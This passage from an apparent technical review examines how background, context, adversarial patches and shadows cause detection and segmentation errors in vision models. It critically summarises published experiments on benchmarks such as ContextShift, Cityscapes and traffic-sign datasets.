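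Larger models trained on the same pictures did better. The gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. The second-largest OpenCLIP model already had a gap of only 11.4 points.

One test is closer to the parking case because it concerns position. For each pair of classes, Gairola and colleagues measured how consistently one object appears in the same direction from the other in COCO, as a rider appears above a horse. The generated layouts did not follow these patterns, so models that relied on them should have recognised objects less often in pairs that usually have a fixed arrangement. The researchers found no measurable effect, with a correlation of −0.09 between variety of arrangement and recognition (95 percent interval −0.26 to 0.09). The test used 221 scenes and only one classifier, so it could easily have missed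 a small effect, and it provides little evidence about detectors.

### One object on thirty backgrounds

STRANGE-Bench has a different drawing of the cow in every scene, so the cow changes along with its surroundings. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) kept the object nearly constant by cutting it out of a COCO photograph and pasting it onto other backgrounds. It used a version of NPMI to measure how well an object suits a type of scene. Pizza, for example, scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

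The main test used 1,079 photographs that each had one labelled object. A program pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds, from the least to the most compatible, and softened the edges. The researchers used only backgrounds without detectable objects. They then compared the detectors' results with those for the original photographs, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25:

| Detector | Change in missed objects | Change in false alarms | Change in all detections | Average precision kept |
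|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% | 93% |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% | 89% |

The increases look enormous partly because the detectors originally missed few objects. We can estimate Faster R-CNN's miss rate from the other columns. Let *m* be its misses and *f* its false alarms per original photograph. With one labelled object per photograph, it outputs (1 − *m*) + *f* boxes. On the new backgrounds it outputs (1 − 3.271*m*) + 0.582*f* boxes, which must equal 65.1 percent of the original total. This gives *m* = 0.133 − 0.026*f*. If the detector originally produced at most one false alarm per photograph, it missed 11 to 13 percent of the objects before the change and 35 to 44 percent after it.

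Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested 4,952 photographs with any number of objects and measured the effect on one object in each. Misses rose by 23.5 to 71.8 percent. Detectors already miss more objects in crowded photographs, so the same number of extra misses is a smaller percentage increase, and the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that the backgrounds had less effect.

### Pasting as a cause of misses

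The pasted objects had no natural shadows and may have been the wrong size for their new scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five degrees of blending, from raw cut-outs to heavy smoothing. The number of missed objects varied, but its relationship to compatibility stayed much the same, so hard edges don't explain that relationship. All five versions could still have had unnatural lighting and scale.

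In another test, which gives a rough idea of the harm from pasting alone, they moved an object to a different place in its own photograph and inpainted the gap. Misses of the moved object rose by 40.7 percent for Faster R-CNN and hardly changed for YOLO26M. Both changes are far smaller than the increases on new backgrounds, although this test used different photographs.

It is more informative to compare pasted objects with other pasted objects. In the photographs with any number of objects, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted how many still had at least one box that overlapped the object well (an IoU of at least 0.5), even if the confidence was as low as 0.01. They divided the pairs of object and background into five equal groups by compatibility:

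| Compatibility | Change in objects with a box | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Low | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| High | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Both the least compatible group of scenes and the middle group contain pasted objects, but the loss was six times as large in the least compatible group. Pasting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss there.

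### Why the most fitting scenes weren't the best

The detectors did best when an object was moderately compatible with its surroundings, rather than highly compatible, as a pizza is with a pizzeria. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, such as the usual lighting, scale and arrangement, and that a pasted object doesn't match them.

That explanation fits another of their results less well. They sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how well each suited its scene, and detectors again did best in the middle group. Compared with that group, misses were 29 to 66 percent higher in the least compatible fifth and 8 to 23 percent higher in the most compatible. Nothing was pasted into these photographs, so the objects had natural lighting and scale.

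Crowding is another possible explanation. Books suit a library, but a photograph of a library may show dozens of small, overlapping books. Since the analysis counted objects rather than photographs, one such photograph would add dozens of difficult objects to the most compatible group. Comparing objects of equal size and visibility could test this.

The peak at medium compatibility is consistent with the findings of Gairola and colleagues, who compared only the extremes of their scale. In both ContextShift results, the least compatible group did worse than the most compatible one. The two benchmarks also differ in whether they score an object's compatibility with accompanying objects or with the type of scene.

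### Missed objects or wrong labels

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar background mainly stops detectors from proposing a box, rather than making them choose a wrong label. In the segmentation experiment by Achara and colleagues, by contrast, models trained on biased data still marked the bird but more often gave it the wrong class. Some of this difference comes from the task, because only a detector can leave out an object when its confidence is low.

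The cut-off of 0.25 therefore affects the number of misses. If the confidence for a cow falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the cow counts as a miss even though the detector still found it. Lowering the cut-off to nearly zero recovered only some of the lost objects, so the cut-off explains only some of the misses. However, some detectors discard their weakest boxes before producing any output, so a box missing from the results may have existed inside the detector with a very low score.

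The nearly constant confidence in the table of five groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Zlotnikov and colleagues averaged confidence only over objects that had a box both before and after the change. The average therefore excludes any object whose confidence fell so far that its box disappeared.

The detectors could have given many wrong labels even though false alarms fell. Each wrong label adds a false alarm, because a cow labelled as a horse counts as both a missed cow and a false horse. But the new backgrounds contained no detectable objects, so they offered fewer chances for other false alarms. Suppose a detector produces 50 false alarms on 100 original photographs, all of them in the background. If it produces 10 in the new backgrounds and mislabels 19 of the pasted objects, the total falls by 42 percent, about as much as for Faster R-CNN.

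The count of objects with a box may also include wrongly labelled objects, because its definition requires enough overlap and a minimum confidence but doesn't mention the class. If boxes of every class count, then a box labelled "horse" around a cow does too. The 22.5 percent loss would then be good evidence that boxes disappeared, but it wouldn't show how many of the remaining boxes had wrong labels.

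The choice of metric also makes the two benchmarks' results look more different than they are. Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled in ContextShift, but it kept 89 percent of its average precision, probably because it also produced fewer false alarms. The five detectors lost between 7 and 22 percent of their average precision, and the ResNet-50 Co-DINO's loss of 17 percent between the typical and unusual COCO photographs falls within that range. Average precision doesn't separate missed objects from wrong labels, so the results from Gairola and colleagues could reflect either error.

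The 227 percent figure also depends on the averaging method. It is an average over the compatibility scale, so wider stretches of the scale count for more, however few backgrounds they contain. In the test with any number of objects, the most compatible fifth of the pairs took up about 60 percent of the scale. If the single-object test was similar, its average depends heavily on scenes that suited the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ordered the backgrounds by a meaningless score, based on the letters in the names of the object and scene, and averaged over groups of equal size. By this measure, Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 126 percent. This is probably a better guide to the effect of an arbitrary change of background, though it still includes misses caused by the pasting itself.

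ContextShift's main test also removed the nearby objects that might cause a wrong label. A person pasted onto an empty street has no car nearby whose label the detector could give them, whereas the elephant that Faster R-CNN labelled a chair was in a furnished living room. A direct test would paste the same person onto an empty street and then between two parked cars. For each miss, it would record whether the detector drew no box around the person or put them inside a box labelled "car".

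## Tracing a wrong label to pixels outside the object

Pasting a person between two parked cars changes everything around the person at once, including the cars, the road and the background. If the label changes, the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the change. Researchers can narrow down the cause without editing whole objects. They can use attribution, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to a label, or they can change only pixels away from the object and check whether its label changes.

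### The least context that keeps a label

*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the smallest part of the surroundings that a network needs to keep its label for a region. Suppose a network has labelled a person as car. The method keeps the person's pixels and replaces everything else with a flat colour. It then restores only as much of the surroundings as it needs to bring the score for "car" back to its original level.

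To do this, a program lays a coarse grid over the picture and gives each cell a value between 0 (flat colour) and 1 (original pixels). These values make up the map *M*. The program looks for the map that minimises

*λ* × (sum of *M*) + average over the region of max(0, *s* − *s*(*M*))

where *s* is the network's score for "car" in the original picture, *s*(*M*) is its score when only the surroundings in *M* are visible, and *λ* is the cost of restoring one cell.

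In an invented example, the score for "car" on the person's pixels is 0.80 in the original picture and 0.30 with all the surroundings removed. Restoring the car on the left takes 20 cells and raises the score to 0.78. If the penalty is 0.01 per restored cell plus the remaining gap from the original score, the total is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The total is 0.50 for restoring nothing and 5.12 for restoring all 512 cells of the grid. Of these three options, the left car is the best explanation of the label because it has the lowest total.

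The map can also stay empty, which means the person's own pixels are enough to produce the label. Hoyer and colleagues got empty maps for some large, clearly visible pedestrians. An empty map for a person labelled "car" would be evidence that context did not cause the error.

A map that isn't empty is harder to interpret, because it shows context that is sufficient for the label but may not be necessary. If either car could restore the score by itself, the smallest map contains only one of them. Removing that car from the photograph might not change the label, because the other car would still be there. The test pictures, such as a person on a flat grey field, are also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for them may depend partly on the grey.

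### Testing the maps with a planted bias

In a street photograph, nobody knows in advance which surroundings the network used, so there is no right answer to check the map against. Hoyer and colleagues therefore made pictures in which they controlled the link between digit and background. Each showed a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half of the background. Other digits never appeared with that texture in the strong version, but sometimes did in the weak version.

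A planted bias is a useful test only if the network learns it. Hoyer and colleagues checked that it had by running the trained networks on pictures without the link, where the IoU for the affected digit fell clearly. They then made maps for the biased pictures and measured how much of each map lay in the half with the linked texture. A random map would score about 50 percent. Their method scored over 90 percent for both versions of the bias. Three methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, did little better than chance.

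The method's maps missed one effect of the planted bias because they show only context that supports a label. When the texture was linked to the digit nine, networks also became worse at recognising fours on pictures without the link, probably because fours look similar to nines and the texture now counted against them. In the parking case, a map for the label "person" could likewise miss the influence of the cars, so the map would have to be made for the wrong label, "car".

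The gradient maps failed on digits, which is a good reason to distrust them. Even a method that works on digits may fail on street scenes, where many cues overlap and the objects vary much more in size.

### Riders, pedestrians and cars

Hoyer and colleagues next applied their method to DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, on the 500 Cityscapes validation photographs. They used the hand-made labels to work out which classes the maps covered. These are some of the results, in percent of the total map:

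| True class and predicted label | Bicycles | Cars | Buildings | Other people | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider labelled rider | 22 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 160 |
| Rider labelled person | 10 | 5 | 24 | 11 | 67 |
| Person labelled person | 3 | 9 | 22 | 5 | 217 |
| Person labelled rider | 18 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 45 |
| Person labelled car | 1 | 32 | 11 | 19 | 29 |

Bicycles made up more of the map when the network labelled someone a rider, whether or not the label was right, probably because a rider differs from a pedestrian mainly in being on something. In one photograph, the network labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms as rider and the rest of the body as person. The map for "rider" covered the pedestrian's arms and the handles of a pushchair, which look somewhat like bicycle handlebars. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the error to the position of the arms and possibly the handles,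 so the surroundings may be only part of the cause.

The last row is the closest match to the parking case. Cars made up 32 percent of the map for people labelled as car, compared with 9 percent for people labelled correctly. But people whom the network labels as car may stand closer to cars. Comparing the maps with the labels immediately around the objects would expose this problem. Hoyer and colleagues made that comparison for each class as a whole, but their table of errors doesn't include it. They also noticed that maps for partly hidden objects tend to follow the whole outline, which for a person behind a car includes the edge of the car.

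The 32 percent also doesn't measure how often context causes this error, because the table excludes photographs with an empty map, in which the network didn't need the surroundings, and photographs in which the program failed to restore at least 90 percent of the score. With only 29 photographs in the row, a few unusual streets could change the figure a lot.

A picture from COCO provides better evidence of cause, though it is a single case. The network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the map highlighted the surroundings. Hoyer and colleagues tested whether the surroundings caused the error by removing them, and the network then labelled the cow correctly.

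### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

A map of pixels shows where the evidence was but not what the network found there. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, trace a prediction back through individual features inside the network. Their method, L-CRP, starts with the score for one object and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats the division layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, its input *i* receives

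*R*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the input's contribution to the unit and *z*ⱼ is the total of all contributions. If a total of 4 consists of 3 from one input and 1 from another, and the unit has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. An input that feeds several units adds up what it gets from each.

The researchers treat each channel of a layer (one feature, computed at every position) as a separate concept. They trace one channel at a time back to the picture to see which parts supplied its evidence. For a horse jumping a hurdle, one relevant channel responded to vertical bars, and its evidence came from the hurdle. They then give each channel a context score, the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's mask or box.

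To check these context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between context score and change in relevance was 0.55 for a U-Net on Cityscapes, 0.68 for DeepLabV3+, 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. These correlations support the method's account of where each channel gets its evidence, but they are weaker support for any claim about wrong labels, because the check measured changes in relevance, not in the prediction.

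Two further tests did examine the prediction. YOLOv6's detection of a frisbee drew on channels that respond to features of dogs, and when the researchers removed the dog from one photograph by inpainting, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee's raw score by about 6 percent on average when a dog was in the picture but hardly changed it otherwise, so the channels weren't supplying much information about the frisbee itself. The 6 percent drop is a small effect. A raw score of 2.00 would fall to 1.88, which is a drop from 88 to 87 percent after the sigmoid function is applied. The missed frisbee must therefore have already scored close to the detector's cut-off, or the inpainting must have removed more information than the dog channels carried.

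The influence between two classes can also be unequal. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 percent of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the person channels lowered the surfboard score more than switching off the surfboard channels lowered the person score. In some pictures, switching off three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard. NPMI can't show this imbalance between classes because it gives each pair a single score. For street scenes, it would be worth calculating both the percentage of cars that appear with a person and the percentage of people who appear with a car.

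### Railway tracks and small objects

Models that match pictures with text can also associate a setting with an object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied one such model, CLIP, in *Concept Regions Matter*. They object to methods that cover parts of a picture, because the result can depend on whether the cover is black, blurred or noisy. Their method groups patches with similar features and prevents CLIP from using one group at a time. A larger drop in the match with the label means that the group contributed more.

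Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs of each of 33 classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings. Averaged across all the pictures with railway tracks, CLIP's top labels were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. CLIP gave these labels even when the object had nothing to do with trains, and the researchers suggest that its training pictures often showed trains and tracks together. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant but labelled it a freight car after the researchers made it smaller in the picture, and the map moved from the elephant to its background.

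The averages are weaker evidence than the elephant, because electric locomotive was one of the 33 classes. The top labels for the other seven settings listed were also among the 33, such as camel for the desert and bullfrog for the swamp. Camel could top the desert list because CLIP labels other objects there as camels, or because it recognises real camels especially well in a desert. Bullet train and freight car weren't among the 33, so those labels were wrong, though some may have gone to pictures of the locomotive. The share of pictures without a train that received a train label would show how often the setting misled CLIP.

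Agarwal and colleagues also sorted CLIP's errors by whether the map overlapped more with the objects or with the background. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they attributed 9.1 percent of errors to the background and 46.6 percent to confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape. The background's share rose to 15.6 percent in the new settings and to 33.9 percent when they also made the objects smaller. CLIP was wrong on 47.8 percent of the pictures in the new settings and 75.0 percent of those with smaller objects, so errors attributed to the background rose from about 7 to 25 percent of all pictures.

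This fits the odds calculation, in which context matters more when the object provides little evidence. But the measure may exaggerate the rise, because a map spread loosely around a tiny object mostly covers background. CLIP also gives one label to a whole picture, so these percentages don't carry over to a segmentation network that must label the elephant and the tracks separately.

### Patterns placed away from the object

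Attribution works back from a label to the surroundings, while the second approach starts with the surroundings. Researchers use a program to search for an adversarial pattern, which is a pattern that changes a network's output. As in the removal experiments, only pixels outside the object can change.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, wanted to know whether networks that use more context are easier to mislead in this way. They compared five networks on 150 Cityscapes photographs with large vehicles. Faint changes to static areas, such as road and buildings, were meant to make the network give vehicles and people the label of the nearest background class. The researchers then repeated the test with the changes kept at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels from any vehicle or person, in pictures 1,024 pixels wide. The last four columns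 show the percentage of targeted pixels that received the intended wrong label:

| Network | mIoU on ordinary pictures | Any distance | 50 pixels or more | 100 pixels or more | 150 pixels or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |

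FCN is a fully convolutional network without an added context module. Changes right beside a car affected it, but changes 50 pixels away had almost no effect, as we would expect if its effective receptive field is small. PSPNet has the pyramid pooling module, while PSANet and DANet use forms of attention. DRN spaces out the pixels in its windows to cover a wider area. (The search stopped once it reached 90 percent, so the three scores of 90 don't show which of those networks is weakest at close range.)

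Nakka and Salzmann's four sensitive networks all have a way to bring in distant pixels. Their figures fit the claim that such networks are more sensitive to these changes better than they fit the paper's broader conclusion, that more accurate networks are more sensitive. DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN but more sensitive, and DANet was only slightly more accurate than FCN but far more sensitive. FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet use the same type of encoder, so the encoder is unlikely to explain the differences among them.

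Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, ran a similar test on the detector YOLOv2. They put a square patch in the top left corner of PASCAL VOC pictures and used only pictures in which it didn't cover any object of the class they wanted the detector to miss. The patch took up less than 6 percent of the picture. They also tested versions of YOLOv2 that use less context. The table shows mean average precision with one patch per class, tested on pictures that hadn't been used to design it:

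| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | Crafted patch | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Trained with a penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained on pictures with out-of-place objects pasted in | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Built with smaller windows in its later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

Limiting the detector's view made it immune to the patch but lowered its score on ordinary pictures by 17 points. Not all of that drop comes from losing context, because smaller windows also reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to recognise. The penalty lowered the score by less than one point, but this version could still use nearby surroundings, because the penalty applies to an inner layer where a cell inside the box has already taken in pixels from beyond its edges. The small drop is therefore only weak evidence that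 YOLOv2 gained little from context.

On KITTI, a set of street photographs, a crafted corner patch lowered average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. Such a patch can therefore make a detector miss pedestrians as well as the household objects and animals in PASCAL VOC.

### Crafted patterns and ordinary streets

These patterns show that pixels far from an object can change its label. They don't show how often anything on a real street does this, because a program designed each pattern for that purpose. In tests by Saha and colleagues, a patch designed for each picture lowered the standard detector's score from 76.0 to 55.4. In their control tests, the score was 76.3 with a white patch in the same corner, 76.2 with random noise, and 75.9 with an ordinary out-of-place object.

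The result for ordinary objects can be true even though the pasted elephant changed the labels of things it didn't touch. Saha and colleagues averaged over many pictures, so a few changed detections would barely affect the score. Their patch also stayed in the corner, while the elephant was sometimes close to other objects. A car that touches a person's outline is more like the elephant than the corner patch.

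Sensitivity to crafted patterns may not predict sensitivity to real objects. In the removal experiments by Shetty and colleagues, the weakest network was almost as sensitive to missing cars as the strongest, while the networks in Nakka and Salzmann's table differ widely in their sensitivity to crafted patterns. This comparison is rough because the networks and measures differ. Running both tests on the same networks would show whether those most easily misled by a distant pattern also depend most on parked cars. Attacks that use a cast shadow are closer to everyday conditions, since shadows are common on roads.

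Two papers from 2026 extend patch tests to transformers, which rely on attention throughout. *OmniPatch* (2026) reports a single patch design that works against both transformer and convolutional segmentation models. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that its patches strongly suppress detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially suppress those by the transformer YOLOS. Attention therefore hasn't made models immune to patches. These results show an effect of context only where the patch stays off the object, because a patch that covers part of a bicycle also hides that part from the model. A test of context on current models would keep the patch outside the object's outline and compare its effect with that of a real object, such as a parked car, in the same place.

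## Shadows mistaken for objects and objects changed by shadows

Shadows can cause wrong labels in three ways. A model may mistake a shadow on the road for an object or a different surface. A shadow may fall across an object, such as a traffic sign, and change how it looks. A model may also miss an object that lacks the dark area that normally appears where an object meets the ground.

A shadow across a sign changes the sign's own pixels, so any resulting error comes from the sign's altered appearance and not, strictly speaking, from its context. The dark area under a car is context because it lies outside the car. A shadow on an empty road also counts as context, even if a model detects it as an obstacle. Shaded road that a model labels as sidewalk is a borderline case, because the shadow has darkened the road's own pixels.

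A model can't identify a shadow from one dark pixel. A surface's brightness in a picture is roughly the light that reaches it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose sunlit ground receives 100 units of light and shaded ground receives 40. Asphalt that reflects 20 percent has a brightness of 20 in the sun and 8 in the shade, and a patch of tar that reflects 8 percent also has a brightness of 8 in full sun. To tell the shaded asphalt from the tar, a model needs other evidence, such as the outline of the dark area or a nearby tree that could have cast a shadow. A model that mistakes a shadow for an object may be using too little context, like the network that labelled a boat on a river as a car.

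Colour sometimes helps to tell a shadow from an object. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, measured shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs, using a colour system that separates lightness from hue. Lightness in the shade averaged 43 percent of its value outside, while the two colour values averaged 99 and 90 percent of theirs. A shadow on asphalt is therefore still grey, so colour distinguishes it from a hedge but not from tar.

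### The dark strip under a car

A car's body blocks most of the light from the sky, so the road beneath it is dark even on a cloudy day. In the 1990s, some driver-assistance programs used this to find vehicles. They measured the usual brightness of the open road, searched for much darker strips, and then looked above each strip for other signs of a vehicle, such as vertical edges. For example, if the road had an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, a program might examine anything more than three standard deviations darker, or below 76. The strip under a car of any colour might have a brightness of 20, well below that threshold. But a tree's shadow with a brightness of 43 would also fall below it, so the program needed to check for the other signs too.

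A neural network can learn a similar cue from its training pictures. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested a version of MonoDepth trained on the KITTI street photographs. MonoDepth uses a single photograph to estimate the distance at every pixel. It doesn't name objects, so they counted an object as detected if it stood out from the road in the distance map.

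On a flat road, the distance to an object follows from the point where it touches the ground:

distance = *fY* / *y*

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *Y* is its height above the road, and *y* is how far the contact point lies below the horizon in the picture. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres up, a contact point 56 pixels below the horizon means a distance of 20 metres. To find out whether MonoDepth relied on this or on the apparent size of objects, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into photographs and varied their size and position separately. When only the position changed, the network still estimated the distance, though it slightly overestimated it. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same.

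A network that works this way has to find the bottom edge of an object. When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the distance map showed flat road in both places. After they added a shadow at the bottom of each, the network detected both, although the fridge appeared only up to the line between its two doors.

Edits to the image of a car suggest why the shadow helped. Removing the middle of the car made little difference, and a car reduced to its bottom and side edges still appeared almost complete in the network's output. Without the bottom edge, the two sides appeared as separate thin objects. The network also detected a plain black triangle, so it seems to need a strong edge near the ground, not specifically a shadow. In KITTI, the shadow under a car supplies that edge in nearly every picture.

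These are example pictures from one network, so they don't show how often a missing shadow makes a network miss an object. The objects pasted into scenes in *ContextShift* had no natural shadows either, so detectors may have missed some of them for that reason rather than because the scene was unfamiliar. However, detectors trained on everyday photographs may depend less on contact with the ground.

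The same cue might also make the network detect an obstacle where there is none. The car reduced to its edges suggests this, because the network filled in a mostly missing body. A shadow with nothing above it would be a better test, since those edges still came from a real car.

### Shaded streets and rooftops

Most published examples of shadow errors don't include counts. One exception is *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which compared a street segmentation model's accuracy on three sets of images. Under heavy cloud, with almost no shadows, many samples scored above 98 percent. With moderate shadows, the scores centred on about 96 percent. With strong shadows, they split into a larger group above 95 percent and a smaller group around 84 percent. The smaller group's error rate was at least three times that of the larger group.

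The low scores came mainly from particular places in partial shade, such as under trees. That makes shadow a likely cause, but direct sunlight also affected the camera, and a street lined with trees may be harder to label in any weather. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the model labeled shadows as objects, confused road with sidewalk, or missed objects in the shade.

Strong shadows don't always mislead segmentation. *HSI-Drive v2.0* (2024) describes a segmentation network for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour instead of the usual three. In a street scene with severe contrasts of light, the network drew no false edges along shadow borders, and most of its errors were small patches in the background. The extra bands may have helped, since shade changes colour less than it changes brightness. But this evidence comes from selected scenes, with no comparison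 to the same scenes from an ordinary camera.

Roofs and trees shade much of the ground in aerial pictures. In *Panoptic Segmentation Meets Remote Sensing*, de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues (2021) labelled images of Brasília in which each pixel covers 24 centimetres. Their better model reached an IoU of 90.6 percent for streets and 97.9 percent for lakes. They say streets are hard to map partly because of shade, and partly because cars and other things cover the road. They also say that shadows cause wrong labels and that errors occur mainly in very dark places, but they show only three example pictures and don't count the errors. Shade also makes hand labelling less consistent, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the hand labels.

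*Feature-Augmented Deep Networks for Multiscale Building Segmentation* (2025) provides an example of shade that alters the object itself. Its measure of missed buildings is

miss factor = (building pixels missed) / (building pixels found)

so a model that finds 800 of 1,000 building pixels has a miss factor of 0.25. At two locations where the model did badly, most images had many building pixels in shadow. The paper's explanation is that shade lowers contrast and hides edges. The model could tell buildings from shadows, so its main fault seems to have been missing shaded roofs, not labelling shadows as buildings. Strong light caused a different error in another image, where the model labelled over 30 percent of the water pixels as building, apparently because glare had made them bright.

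That explanation would be more convincing if we knew what share of roofs were shaded at the locations where the model did well. Few researchers can calculate such figures, because most benchmarks don't mark shadows. *ShadowCast* (2026) presents a method that adds artificial shadows to aerial training images. To calculate IoU separately inside and outside the shade, the researchers had to outline the real shadows by hand in ten test images from each of three benchmarks. A lower IoU in the shade could still have another cause, because shaded ground may contain things that are harder to label, such as narrow courtyards. Comparing photographs of the same place at different times of day would avoid that problem.

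### Shadows cast across traffic signs

Experiments with traffic signs vary the shadow while keeping the sign the same. Zhong and colleagues used two small networks that classify cropped pictures of signs, one trained on 16 kinds of US sign (the LISA dataset) and one on 43 kinds of German sign (GTSRB). For each test picture, a program searched for a triangular shadow that would make the network misclassify the sign. The program had access to the network's scores but not its internal workings. The shadows lay on the sign itself, unlike the patches that researchers put in the corner of a picture to mislead a detector.

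With digital shadows of average darkness, which left the shaded area with 43 percent of its lightness, the search succeeded for 98.2 percent of the US pictures and 90.5 percent of the German ones. With weaker shadows that left 70 percent, the rates fell to 72.7 and 66.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues had already excluded pictures in which the sign was dark or in shade.

Zhong and colleagues also cast real shadows. Outdoors, they filmed a 25 mph speed limit sign as the camera approached it. The network misclassified all 220 frames, 95.9 percent of them as a 35 mph sign, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the error. Indoors, with a flashlight, they filmed four signs for 100 frames each, and the network misclassified 95 to 100 percent of the frames. These rates come from five videos, and consecutive frames of one sign are nearly identical, so 220 misclassified frames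 are much weaker evidence than 220 misclassified signs would be. In the outdoor test, they also drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame. A complete system would have to find the sign first, and the experiment didn't test how the shadow would affect that step.

Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) with digital shadows designed to mislead a different network. They also tried a defence that uses descriptions of each sign, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop", during training. The extra training steps pull the network's features for a picture towards the description of the correct sign. These are the percentages of German signs that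 each network classified correctly:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Shadows, standard training | Shadows, training with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 56.7 | 65.9 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 68.1 | 76.3 |

With standard training, the shadows lowered each network's score by 28 to 39 points. A shadow that misleads one network therefore often misleads others, which suggests that it damages evidence they all use. The transformers scored higher than the convolutional networks on German signs, but on US signs all four networks scored between 58 and 62 percent.

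Training with descriptions helped every network, but the networks still misclassified between a quarter and a third of the shaded signs. Part of the improvement had little to do with shadows, since ResNet-18 also gained 4.0 points on ordinary pictures. The content of the descriptions mattered. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant content, ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded signs fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5.

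Several common defences reduced accuracy. Smoothing the picture with a median filter lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded German signs by 12.8 points. Such filters remove fine noise but leave shadows in place, because a shadow is a large, even change. Randomly resizing and padding the picture lowered accuracy on the shaded signs by 29.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 22.0 points, so most of the loss wasn't specific to shadows.

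Zhong and colleagues retrained their networks with random shadows on the training pictures, then searched again for shadows that would mislead the retrained networks. The search's success rate fell from 98.3 to 59.1 percent on US signs and from 90.5 to 74.4 percent on German ones, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 0.1 point. This is a stricter test than the one by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, who didn't redesign their shadows to mislead the improved networks. Their physical test doesn't make up for this, because it used printed patches instead of shadows.

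### Sunlight mistaken for lane markings

Sunlit gaps in a shadow can also mislead a model. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested bright stripes of sunlight inside a larger shadow on the road, and three lane detectors mistook them for painted markings.

The paper attributes the error to removing shadows from the image before detecting lanes, because this step may treat any bright area inside a shadow as real. A simpler explanation is that a long, pale stripe on dark asphalt looks like paint. Running the same detector with and without shadow removal could distinguish between these explanations.

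When the researchers connected a driving simulator to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, one false marking didn't make the car leave its lane, because the program went back to the real markings or the kerb. When the light imitated a whole lane, the car left its path in up to 100 percent of runs in two of the three scenarios. On a miniature road, brighter stripes caused the error sooner. The camera moved about 64 centimetres before the first error with the dimmest stripes and about 10 centimetres with the brightest.

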